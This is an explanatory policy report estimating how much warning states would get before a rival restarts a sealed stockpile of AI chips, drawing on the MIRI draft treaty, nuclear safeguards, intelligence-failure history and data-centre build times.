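# Warning time before a sealed stockpile of AI chips is restarted

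## Stored chips, destroyed chips and what counts as breakout

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known are the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centres. Advanced AI needs large numbers of these chips, and inspectors can count them, so several proposals for an international limit on AI rely on controlling the chips. Under a strict limit, states would own more chips than they were allowed to use. They could destroy the surplus, or switch it off, seal it and keep it.

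A sealed stockpile is a worry because its owner could break the seals and run the chips again. How bad that would be depends largely on the warning time, which is the time between other states becoming convinced that a restart is under way and the chips running. No such stockpile exists, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of its warning time. Any estimate has to draw on data-centre construction, supply chains for parts, and nuclear safeguards (the inspections that check whether states divert nuclear material to weapons). Readers need to know whether a figure built this way is a measurement, a named source's estimate or an assumption for illustration.

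### Why training takes thousands of chips

Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, a little at a time, until the model's output improves. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. They compare stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a chip that works twice as fast counts as two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the H100's capacity at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

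Their paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They estimate that 16 H100s, at an efficiency they call realistic but optimistic, would need 7.3 days to do a 10^22 FLOP training run and two years to do a 10^24 FLOP one. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

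The rest is division: training time equals total operations divided by the number of chips times the speed of each. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would finish the 10^24 run in about 28 hours. A run a hundred times larger would take them four months, and would take sixteen chips two centuries. (Real clusters do somewhat worse, because adding chips never adds speed in full proportion.)

Large-scale training also requires chips to exchange results constantly, because each works on a share of the problem and the next round of adjustments depends on those results. This requires very fast links between chips, as MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier verification research explains. Scher and colleagues point out that chips joined only by slow cables can still run a finished model but, with the algorithms of 2025, cannot train a large one. Loose chips in a warehouse become computing capacity only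 when somebody adds a network, power, cooling and a building, and much of the warning time for a stored stockpile comes from that work.

However, the chips may not need to share a building. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume as a worst case that developers will be able to split training across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. In that case, a state could restart its stockpile in several small data centres, and other states would have to watch small sites as well as large ones.

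### Destroy, supervise or seal

Destruction is the easiest option to verify, because an inspector who has watched a chip being shredded never has to check it again, while an intact chip needs monitoring for as long as it exists. Destruction also slows down a state that cheats. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. A state that shredded its chips but kept its factories would recover much sooner. In milder versions, each side destroys only a fraction of its stock.

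MIRI puts the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at around $500,000, so 100,000 of them would have cost roughly $3 billion. A state that destroyed that many and later changed its mind would have to buy them all again.

At the other extreme, states could let the surplus run under supervision, for example to serve existing models to the public. That keeps nearly all the economic value but is the hardest option for inspectors, who have to establish what a working chip is computing. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and would put inspectors in the building from the start. Aaron Scher is an author of both reports, though Harack and colleagues note that they do not all endorse every claim in theirs. The reports differ partly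 because Harack and colleagues want methods that would work even for military and intelligence users with secrets to protect.

Sealed storage is a middle option between monitoring chips in use and destroying them. Checking that a chip is off is simpler than checking what it computes, since a chip that is off draws no power and gives off no heat. The owner also keeps an asset, and the parties can reverse the measure if the agreement ends. A government that expects to be allowed its chips back in some years therefore has a reason to prefer storage to destruction. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that most proposals envisage an end to the agreement, because broad restrictions also forgo the benefits of AI. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for relaxing the limits.

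The economic reason for keeping the chips would fade faster than the danger of a restart, though. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically have a life cycle of only a few years. A stock sealed for ten years would probably sell for little, but unless the hardware had decayed, it would still hold as many H100-equivalents as when it was sealed. Sealing or shredding the declared chips would also leave any undeclared chips untouched.

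### The MIRI draft and its gap

The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, is the most detailed text of an agreement so far. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Any cluster of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a declared facility that is open to monitoring. States would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find, list and consolidate these clusters. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

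The ceiling of 16 is a compromise. A cheat with 16 chips would need two years to reach the prohibited scale, and very few private individuals own that many. A lower ceiling would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100.

Article V treats surplus, broken and decommissioned chips as working chips until the coalition's technical body certifies their destruction, and it bans salvaging parts from them without that body's permission. Under Article VII, if the body concludes it cannot tell what a set of chips is doing, the owner must power off the hardware, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that it stays off.

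That second provision is the start of a storage regime, but the draft does not specify whether the racks (the cabinets that hold the chips) keep their network cables, whether the chips may leave the building, who holds the spare parts, or how long a restart should take. Scher and colleagues concede that letting chips exist may leave others little time to stop a state that flouts the agreement, and their Article VI would allow a cap on yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling. They decline to recommend destruction because they think monitoring can work and doubt that the extra time is worth shutting off every AI chip.

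The closest published idea to a deliberate stockpile comes from a different plan. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends, rather than forecasts, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country builds its new data centres within easy reach of the other, so that the computing power would not survive a collapse of the deal. A LessWrong post by one of the plan's co-authors, *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, adds that both sides would keep "cold storage" stashes to return to after a collapse. These would be smaller than the stock in use and would reflect the balance of power before the deal. Forethought's critique of the plan, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, gives the split as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else.

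The parties intend to restart these stashes, unlike a sealed surplus, and a restart would show the other side that the deal had already collapsed. Neither the post nor the critique gives a start-up time. As the 80-to-8 split illustrates, storing any stockpile preserves the balance of power from the day it was sealed, and a state at a disadvantage may prefer that everyone's chips be destroyed.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

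Governments are a long way from any of this. In September 2026 a proposal from within the AI industry to slow frontier development was quickly rejected. President Trump said that America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*), and the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be possible. But later that month the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

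Trump and President Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The US government also said that the leaders want humans involved in any military decision made with AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work. No agreement requires any chips to be stored or destroyed.

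### Four ways to store chips

"Storage" could mean several quite different things, and the differences decide how much work a restart would take.

- Sealed in place: complete racks stay in their data centre, switched off and under seal.
- Stripped in place: the racks stay in their data centre, but the parties have removed network or cooling parts.
- Warehoused, hall ready: the chips sit somewhere else, while a building with power and cooling stands available for them.
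- Warehoused, no hall: the chips sit somewhere else, and their owner has no suitable building to put them in.

The power-off rule in the MIRI draft would most likely produce the first of these, since it only requires the owner to switch the hardware off.

### When the clock starts and stops

Arms-control writers use "breakout" for a state's rapid move out of an agreement, but they differ on when breakout is complete. Scher and colleagues at MIRI define it as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it, and they measure breakout time until the attempt succeeds. For a stockpile, it is more practical to measure only until the chips are running, because engineers can estimate how long a hall takes to power up, while nobody can say with much confidence how long the owner would then need to build a superintelligence. Breakout in this narrower sense means restoring prohibited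 computing capacity in breach of an agreement, either by restarting stored chips or by replacing destroyed ones. A breakout time of two months in this sense would be longer under MIRI's definition, which also includes the time needed for training and research.

Breakout is complete when a chosen number of H100-equivalents, the target capacity, is running. The target has to be the same in every case compared, because a low one makes the cheater look faster. A few dozen chips, for example, might be running within a day wherever they had been stored, and few outsiders would notice.

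Restart time, breakout time and warning time all end at that line but start at different points. Restart time begins with the first preparation, open or hidden. Breakout time begins with the first open breach, such as a broken seal or unauthorised chip production. Warning time begins when the other parties are convinced that a breakout is under way. The dates in this example are illustrative assumptions.

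| Day | Event | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The state quietly orders network parts | Restart time starts |
| 60 | It breaks the seals | Breakout time starts |
| 70 | Other parties are convinced | Warning time starts |
| 100 | Target capacity is running | All three stop |

Restart time here is 100 days, breakout time is 40 days and warning time is 30 days. Whether 30 days is enough depends on the response time, which is how long the other parties need to stop, offset or deter the breakout once they are convinced. If they need 45 days, their response will be 15 days late.

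Warning can come before the breach. The order on day 0 is a possible indicator, an observable event that is more likely if a state is preparing a breakout than if it is not. Suppose the other parties learn of this order and a few similar ones, and by day 40 are convinced that the state is preparing a breakout. Their warning time is then 60 days, which is longer than the breakout time and leaves them 15 days to spare.

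## How warning time is calculated

A state preparing to restart its stored chips leaves a trail of indicators, and some give much more warning than others. Three numbers determine how much. L is the number of days from the indicator's appearance until the chips reach target capacity. D, the detection delay, is the number of days before another state notices the indicator. A, the assessment delay, is the further time before that state is convinced that a breakout is under way. What remains is the warning:

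warning = L − D − A

If the result is negative, the other parties become convinced only after the chips are running.

A government needs to be convinced only once, so its warning time is the longest warning from any indicator it notices. That warning is sufficient if it is at least as long as the response time, R. This means that noticing, assessing and responding must together take no longer than L (D + A + R ≤ L).

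Take two indicators, an order for network parts and a broken seal. All the numbers here are assumptions for illustration.

| Days | Parts order | Seal break |
|---|---|---|
| Lead before target capacity (L) | 150 | 20 |
| Detection delay (D) | 60 | 1 |
| Assessment delay (A) | 30 | 3 |
| Warning (L − D − A) | 60 | 16 |
| Left over after a 45-day response | 15 | −29 |

The order gives enough warning if someone notices it. If nobody does, the first warning is the seal break, which gives 16 days, and the response comes 29 days late.

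The state breaks the seals 130 days after placing the order. If that is the first open breach, the breakout time is only 20 days, a third of the warning that the order gives. A government that watches only for breaches can never have more warning than the breakout time, even with perfect sensors.

Better monitoring could help with the order, which could go unnoticed for up to 75 days (150 − 30 − 45) and still leave time to respond. It would not be enough for the seal break, which would give only 20 days of warning even if everyone saw and believed it at once. The parties would have to respond faster, or store the chips in a form that takes at least 49 days to restart once the seals are off.

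*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies nearly the same test to an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. The time to detect a secret advance, plus the time to restart one's own programme, must be shorter than the time the cheater needs to catch up. Gan cites a 1989 US assessment of how to verify START, the treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging how much the cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. These correspond roughly to D, A and R.

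In Gan's model, detection is random. If findings arrive at an average rate m, the chance of at least one within a period w is 1 − e^(−mw). The 15 days to spare in the table depend on other states noticing the parts order after exactly 60 days. If they instead take 60 days on average, the chance that they notice it within the 75 days available is 1 − e^(−75/60), or about 71%, which leaves a chance of about 29% that the warning comes too late.

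Monitoring can deter a breakout even if it would probably fail to stop one. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a 32% chance of catching a cheating country in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because a country that is caught ends up in an open race instead of ahead. But a country that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Gan also finds that the time available to detect cheating shrinks while the agreement lasts. The cheater's catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two, because both countries keep adding computing capacity. A ten-month detection delay would therefore be short enough at the start but too long a year later.

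Those figures measure how fast one country's AI could overtake another's, so they can't be used to estimate how fast a state could switch on a stockpile. However, L for a stockpile could also shrink during an agreement, for instance if data centres became faster to build. The parties would then have to set shorter deadlines for detection.

### False alarms

States order network parts for many ordinary reasons. To judge what an order means, an analyst needs to know how often breakouts happen, how often such orders precede them, and how often such orders appear anyway. Bayes' rule combines the three:

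chance of breakout given the indicator = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the chance of a breakout as estimated before anyone sees the indicator, h is the share of breakouts in which the indicator appears, and f is the share of ordinary years in which it appears.

In a hypothetical example, a breakout has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and a suspicious pattern of orders appears in 80% of years with a breakout and 10% of years without one. Out of 1,000 years, 20 would contain a breakout, and the pattern would appear in 16 of those. It would also appear in 98 of the other 980 years. Only 16 of the 114 years with the pattern would contain a breakout, so seeing the pattern raises the chance of a breakout from 2% to about 14%.

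If a seal break appears in 99% of breakouts, and in 1% of ordinary years because somebody damages a seal by accident, there are about 20 real alarms and 10 false ones. The chance of a breakout then rises to about 67%, which is still well short of proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, classes a missing or damaged seal as an "anomaly", meaning something that might result from a diversion of material and that inspectors have to resolve.

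Signs therefore tend to be more ambiguous the earlier they appear. The order in the first example gave 60 days of warning, but there was still a six-in-seven chance that nothing was wrong. An assessment delay of 30 days seems too short for evidence that weak.

How certain a government must be before it is convinced is partly a political choice. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives the example of the 1963 negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Daley points out that these numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept and did not come from technical experts. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

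The choice also depends on the losses the response would cause. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model an analyst who must decide when to alert a leader to a possible attack. An alert causes a fixed loss whether or not the attack comes, and a missed attack causes a much larger one. They count an attack as missed if the alert arrives too late for the planned response. In a simplified version of their model, with a single decision by someone indifferent to risk, an alert is worthwhile once the chance of an attack exceeds the loss from the alert divided by the loss from missing the attack.

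Suppose an unanswered breakout would do ten times as much damage as a false alarm. The threshold is then 10%, and the parts order, at 14%, is enough to act on. If the response would do half as much damage as the breakout, the threshold is 50% and a government would wait for the signal from the seals. A government can therefore request an extra inspection on evidence that would never justify a drastic measure, so the same indicators may give plenty of warning for one response and none for another. In the full model, the analyst can also wait for the next signal, which reduces false alarms but leaves less time to respond.

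### Combining several indicators

Several weak indicators can together make a strong case. The calculation is easiest with odds. A 2% chance is odds of 2 to 98, and each new indicator multiplies the odds by h/f, which is how many times more likely the indicator is in a breakout than in an ordinary year. For the pattern of orders, h/f is 8. Suppose that an unusual request for grid power and a burst of hiring each have the same rates as the pattern of orders.

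| Evidence (illustrative) | Odds multiplied by | Chance of breakout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% |
| Orders | 8 | 14% |
| Orders and power request, independent | 64 | 57% |
| Orders, power request and hiring, independent | 512 | 91% |
| Orders and power request, shared cause | 12.8 | 21% |

With three independent indicators, the other parties could be confident of a breakout before anyone broke a seal. Warning time would still start only once they had noticed and assessed the last of the three.

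Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the indicators are independent, meaning that the presence of one does not make the others more likely, both in ordinary years and in a breakout. But indicators often share an innocent cause. A company that builds a lawful data centre needs network parts, grid power and workers at about the same time. The last row of the table shows the result if the power request appears in half of ordinary years with suspicious orders, instead of a tenth. The request is then only 1.6 times as likely in a breakout, and it raises the chance of a breakout from 14% to 21%.

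Three reports that trace back to one informant are worth little more than one report, so Blum and Paté-Cornell treat dependent sources as a single source. Whenever a source makes a new report, they also reassess all of that source's earlier reports.

The best indicators to add are ones that fail for different reasons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification for rules on AI. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, which all depend on people. The technical layers mostly observe running chips, so they would record little while a state was still preparing a restart. Early warning would therefore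 depend more on people who knew about the orders and plans, but Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of all three layers that depend on people unclear.

### How the IAEA sets its detection goals

Nuclear safeguards are a precedent for working backwards from L to the D that inspectors should aim for. The IAEA starts from the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal components of a bomb. It fixes the amount of material in advance, as the target capacity does for chips. This amount is called a "significant quantity", and for plutonium it is 8 kg.

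The conversion times below are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*. The 2001 edition also lists timeliness goals, the target detection times that inspectors use to decide how often to visit.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
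| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times pessimistically assume that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes on substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. An equivalent estimate for stored chips would assume that the owner had a data hall, spare parts and a practised crew ready.

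The IAEA also decides in advance how much error to accept. Inspectors checking a state's accounts of its material plan for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where they want high confidence and a 20% chance where they accept low confidence. They usually keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. The 2001 edition permits longer detection goals in a state where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

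Finke reasons in a similar way about how much notice a state should give before leaving an AI agreement. Finke considers an outsider that has obtained enough chips to rival the members and has started building a data centre to house the chips. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice. Members that gave notice when construction began would be free of the agreement's limit by about the time the outsider could finish.

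Meeting the IAEA's goals would not guarantee any warning in the sense used here. Under the 2001 edition, the detection time should correspond approximately to the conversion time. D is then about equal to L, which leaves no time for assessment or response. For metal, the goal is longer than the conversion time, so inspectors could meet it by detecting a diversion after 30 days and still be about three weeks too late.

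*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) calls this mismatch puzzling. Cochran accepts the estimate of 7–10 days, based on a calculation that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But Cochran thinks even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state, because it would not leave time for the agency's staff to report to its Board of Governors and for the Board to report to the UN Security Council.

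Actual inspections are also less frequent than the goals call for. Cochran attributes this to limited resources and resistance from member states, and notes that the advisory group that proposed the numbers in 1977 described them as provisional guidelines, not requirements. The goals apply to material that inspectors know about. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the earlier safeguards system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although the weapons programmes behind them were discovered or ended before they produced a weapon. Baker knows of no major failure by the stronger system that followed.

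In the agency's defence, its stated objective includes deterring diversion through the risk of early detection, and deterrence can work even when detection is uncertain or late, as Gan's model illustrates. But parties to a chip agreement who wanted time to intervene would need a stricter rule, with a maximum detection delay of L − A − R instead of L. For the parts order, the maximum delay would be 75 days instead of 150.

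### Why governments react late to good indicators

The history of surprise attacks suggests that much of A is delay from causes other than the time analysts need to study the evidence.

The classic study is Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor*, on the Japanese attack of December 1941. The US government had much of the relevant information, but it was scattered among agencies. Some of it got lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed it. In the book's foreword, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling called the failure "a supremely ordinary blunder" by a remarkably well-informed government.

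American analysts also misread the absence of signals. Blum and Paté-Cornell note that US listening posts last picked up radio traffic they attributed to the Japanese carriers on 26 November. Over the next ten days, several intelligence reports stated that there was no indication of fleet movement. But a US military study from that March had already warned that a raiding force might reach Hawaii without warning from intelligence, so the lack of signals was partly what analysts could expect before an attack.

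The equivalent mistake with chips would be to be too reassured by a lack of suspicious orders. On the figures above, the lack of orders lowers the chance of a breakout from 2% to about 0.5%. It lowers the chance by much less if a careful cheat would have bought the parts years earlier.

Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, argues that intelligence services generally do warn, and that attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe them. Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion of 1941 but thought he could avert it by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative. Betts had already argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganisation of intelligence could prevent such failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and the largest errors come from the psychology of leaders. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws from this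 work the paradox that failures are inevitable even though accurate signals always exist before a major one.

This literature probably makes warning look worse than it is. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observes that scholars have concentrated on isolated cases of failure. Historians write less about attacks that the attacker called off because the victim was ready, and signals are easier to pick out in hindsight. But the cases show that a government can hold good evidence and fail to act on it, so assuming a short A is risky.

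Ikani judges a warning by whether analysts understand the threat in time, whether their message reaches the right people, and whether those people are receptive. A can be divided into the same three stages. For example, the 30 days for the parts order might consist of 10 for analysis, 5 for communication and 15 for a decision. An international inspectorate that pooled everyone's evidence could shorten the first two stages, which would address much of the problem Wohlstetter described. It would have less effect on the third, which depends on the leaders Betts worries about.

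Leaders also have an understandable reason to hesitate. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* points out that a policymaker who acts on a warning that proves wrong suffers visible harm, such as lost political capital, damaged relationships or a reputation for raising false alarms. If six out of seven alarms about parts orders are false, a leader who has already acted on a false one will be slower to act on the next.

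Leaders may be tempted to wait for clearer evidence, but in the example this would lose most of the warning time. If the other parties notice the order on day 60 but their leaders decline to act on it until the seals break on day 130, they become convinced on day 134. The assessment delay for the order is then 74 days instead of 30, and the warning falls from 60 days to 16, the same as the seal break alone would have given.

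Estimates of warning time should therefore assume a long A for early, ambiguous indicators, and a short A only where the parties have agreed beforehand how they will react. In the kind of agreement Daley considers, the parties would decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and how they will respond to it. They could also set deadlines for resolving suspicious orders. In the example, there are 90 days between the order's discovery and target capacity, and the response takes 45 days. That would leave 45 days for the owner to explain the order and for the other parties to decide whether they believe the explanation.

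## The steps from sealed storage to running chips

The leads of 150 and 20 days in the example with the parts order and the seal break were assumptions. Real leads would depend on how much work a restart takes and the order of that work. The owner of a warehoused stock needs a building with power and cooling. It then has to move the chips there, replace failed units, install the racks, connect them to the coolant and to each other, test everything, load the software and start a job. The owner of a stock sealed in its own data centre can skip much of this.

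From here on, the target capacity is 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of that size would finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about twelve days. It is large but no longer a record. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, at about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026.

Newer stock takes less work because it needs fewer racks to reach the same target. At 64 to a rack, 100,000 H100s fill about 1,560 racks. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips of 2025 each count as roughly 2.5 H100s and are installed 72 to a rack, so 40,000 of them in about 550 racks would match 100,000 H100s.

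### The first Colossus cluster

The best-known fast build is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI set up in Memphis in 2024. xAI brought about 100,000 H100s online in 122 days inside an existing factory shell, according to the *S-1/A*, the share-sale prospectus of SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026. The chips draw about 130 megawatts (MW). NVIDIA says training began 19 days after the first rack reached the floor.

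The 19 days seem to cover only about a third of the cluster. When training started on 22 July 2024, xAI had around 32,000 chips, according to an outside estimate quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live*. Semafor's *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone* reports that all 100,000 first ran together in late September, about 84 days from the first rack to the full cluster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large data centres, dates the full 100,000 to 2 September, which would make it 61 days. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* reports that Nvidia's chief executive said the whole cluster took 19 days, but this doesn't fit either date.

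The 122-day figure is harder to check because xAI did not publish a start date. Musk gave the figure on 2 September, and counting back 122 days gives 3 May. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI chose the site only in June, though that may be when the choice became public. If the work started on 3 May, xAI spent 61 days on the building before the first rack arrived on 3 July.

xAI also had advantages that other builders lack. It started with a standing factory and, as Fortune notes, drew on chips meant for Musk's car company Tesla. The grid could supply only 8 MW when training began, so xAI brought in mobile gas generators. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, point out that it ran turbines before it had formal air permits, and they consider the project unrepresentative for that reason. A state in a hurry could have all the same advantages, so Colossus is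 a reasonable model for a fast restart, if not for an ordinary one.

### Builds in 2025 and 2026

xAI's second Memphis site looks faster still on the company's figures. SpaceX gives 91 days for the first 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2 and 64 days for the next 110,000 chips, which were GB300s. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which dates the work from satellite images, has land clearing starting on 28 February 2025 and the first cluster online around 19 October, 233 days later.

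The two counts probably start at different points. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that xAI bought the warehouse on 7 March, had some racks inside by July and had about 200 MW of cooling on site by 22 August. Ninety-one days before 19 October is 20 July, so the company seems to have counted from roughly when the racks arrived. The building work before that took about 142 days. The 64 days for the second cluster probably also exclude most of the building work, since Epoch AI places that cluster 169 days after the first.

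The developer, Crusoe, began vertical construction at Abilene in September 2024. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that thousands of people worked around the clock and that the first two buildings were operational after 12 months, faster than any comparable project Cleanview had measured. Phillips-Robins and colleagues date the first chip deliveries to June 2025 and estimate that about 100,000 GB200s were running by December.

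The table separates the time spent on buildings from the time spent on chips. The dates are partly inferred, as explained above. The last column is the number of racks divided by the number of days in the previous column.

| Cluster | Building work before the first racks | First racks to all chips running | Racks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, 100,000 H100s | 61 days | about 84 days | 19 |
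| Colossus 2, first 110,000 chips | about 142 days | 91 days | 17 |
| Colossus 2, next 110,000 chips | mostly done already | 64 days | 24 |
| Abilene, first 100,000 chips | about 9 months | about 6 months | 8 |

Typical projects take much longer, nearly all because of the building and its power supply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that US sites in Epoch AI's database took an average of 13 months from the start of the project to first operation if they had their own power plants, and 25 months if they were on the grid. They raise these to 18 and 30 months for future projects, partly because the queue for grid connections is growing and partly because the database may over-represent fast builds. Their overall estimate is 24 months for the United States, 22 for the United Arab Emirates and 42 for Germany, and they allow another year to fill a 100 MW site. Their ten countries do not include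 China, which is an unfortunate gap because an agreement would depend on it.

Other figures roughly agree. SpaceX cites an industry benchmark of two years for building a 100 MW data centre on an empty site. For gigawatt-scale sites, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range from just over one year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to a full gigawatt. Even well-funded projects can fall behind schedule. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* moved the expected opening of Abilene's last two buildings from July to November.

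### Preparing the hall and moving the chips

An owner with a suitable hall still has to test it. Technicians connect load banks, which draw as much power as the servers will, then cut the grid supply to see whether the backup takes over, and run the cooling at full capacity. These checks take about three weeks in Giga Energy's *How Giga Builds AI-Ready Data Centers*, a builder's account of its own schedule. A hall that has been maintained and tested regularly might need only a few days. In an idle hall, the pumps could have seized or the batteries died, and the utility may have promised the hall's power to another customer.

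The chips can travel while this goes on. A hundred thousand H100s come in 12,500 servers with eight chips each. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model*, a small AI company's account of setting up a cluster, gives the weight of one server as 200 pounds. The whole stock therefore weighs about 1,100 tonnes, or around 60 lorry loads by weight, and would probably need more lorries because racks are bulky and fragile. Transport would take days, and installation can start when the first load arrives.

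Inspection may take longer. Imbue's cluster had 4,088 H100s in 511 new servers. About 10% of the servers failed to boot because of faults such as miswired cables, broken power supplies and missing internal wires. Technicians also had to reseat internal cables, which come loose easily during maintenance, in about a quarter of all the servers. At the same rates, a stockpile of 12,500 servers would need about 4,400 repairs. Assuming crews completed 150 a day, the work would take 29 days.

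Stored servers would have worked before they were sealed, so they should have fewer assembly faults than new ones. Ageing and transport could cause other faults, and Imbue's rates are a stand-in for all these faults. An owner with a large enough stock could avoid most of the repairs. With 111,000 chips in storage, it could leave a tenth of them unrepaired and still reach the target.

### Racks, cooling loops and network

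Installing racks is repetitive work that several crews can do at once. Lockwood notes that xAI divided Colossus into four halls of 25,000 chips, which would let crews fill one hall while another was being tested. At 24 racks a day, the fastest pace in the table, an owner could install 550 racks of newer chips in 23 days. At Abilene's pace of 8 a day, 1,560 racks of H100s would take 195 days. Abilene's pace probably depended on when new chips arrived and buildings opened, as well as on labour, so 195 days is a cautious upper estimate for an owner who already has the chips.

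Most of these racks are liquid-cooled, so crews have to connect each one to the building's pipes, flush out debris, fill the loop with coolant and check for leaks before switching on the chips. None of the builders publishes a separate time for this work, but the Colossus and Abilene times include it, along with work on the network. A leak would normally delay one hall rather than the whole site.

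More can go wrong with the network. Imbue's 4,088 chips needed 320 switches and about 10,000 links. At the same ratio, 100,000 chips would need about 250,000 links. Most would probably be optical cables with a transceiver (a plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light and back) at each end. When Imbue switched its network on, the management software could not detect the switches. The wiring plan was also wrong, and the top level formed eight separate networks instead of one. After the rewiring, almost every switch port overheated because hot air was leaking back through gaps in the racks. Many links then failed intermittently, but only under heavy traffic, so nobody could have found those faults in advance.

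A stock sealed with its cables in place should avoid most of this, because its wiring has already worked. If the parties have removed the network parts, the owner has to refit them. At five minutes per link, 100 technicians each working ten hours a day would refit the roughly 100,000 links for 40,000 newer chips in about 8 days. At ten minutes per link, they would need 42 days to refit the 250,000 links for 100,000 H100s.

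### Testing, software and the first large job

A burn-in test runs the hardware at full load so that weak parts fail before the real work starts. Crusoe, which rents out AI chips, first tests the links between chips within each server, then the network between servers, and finally runs real training jobs across many machines. SF Compute, a marketplace for computing time, requires at least 48 hours of burn-in in its *Cluster Technical Requirements*. The hardware vendor RDP recommends at least 72 hours for a cluster and reports that large or liquid-cooled clusters commonly take five to seven days. A state could skip burn-in, but it would then find the same faults during training.

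Loading the cluster software can overlap with burn-in for the halls that finish first. The main risk is a small problem that affects every machine at once. At Imbue, the clocks on new servers were so inaccurate that security checks blocked all software installation. Servers left without power for years might well have the same problem. RackN, which sells software for this job, claims that one of the largest cloud companies took seven days to reset a cluster between training jobs. An owner that had saved a working configuration might need only a day.

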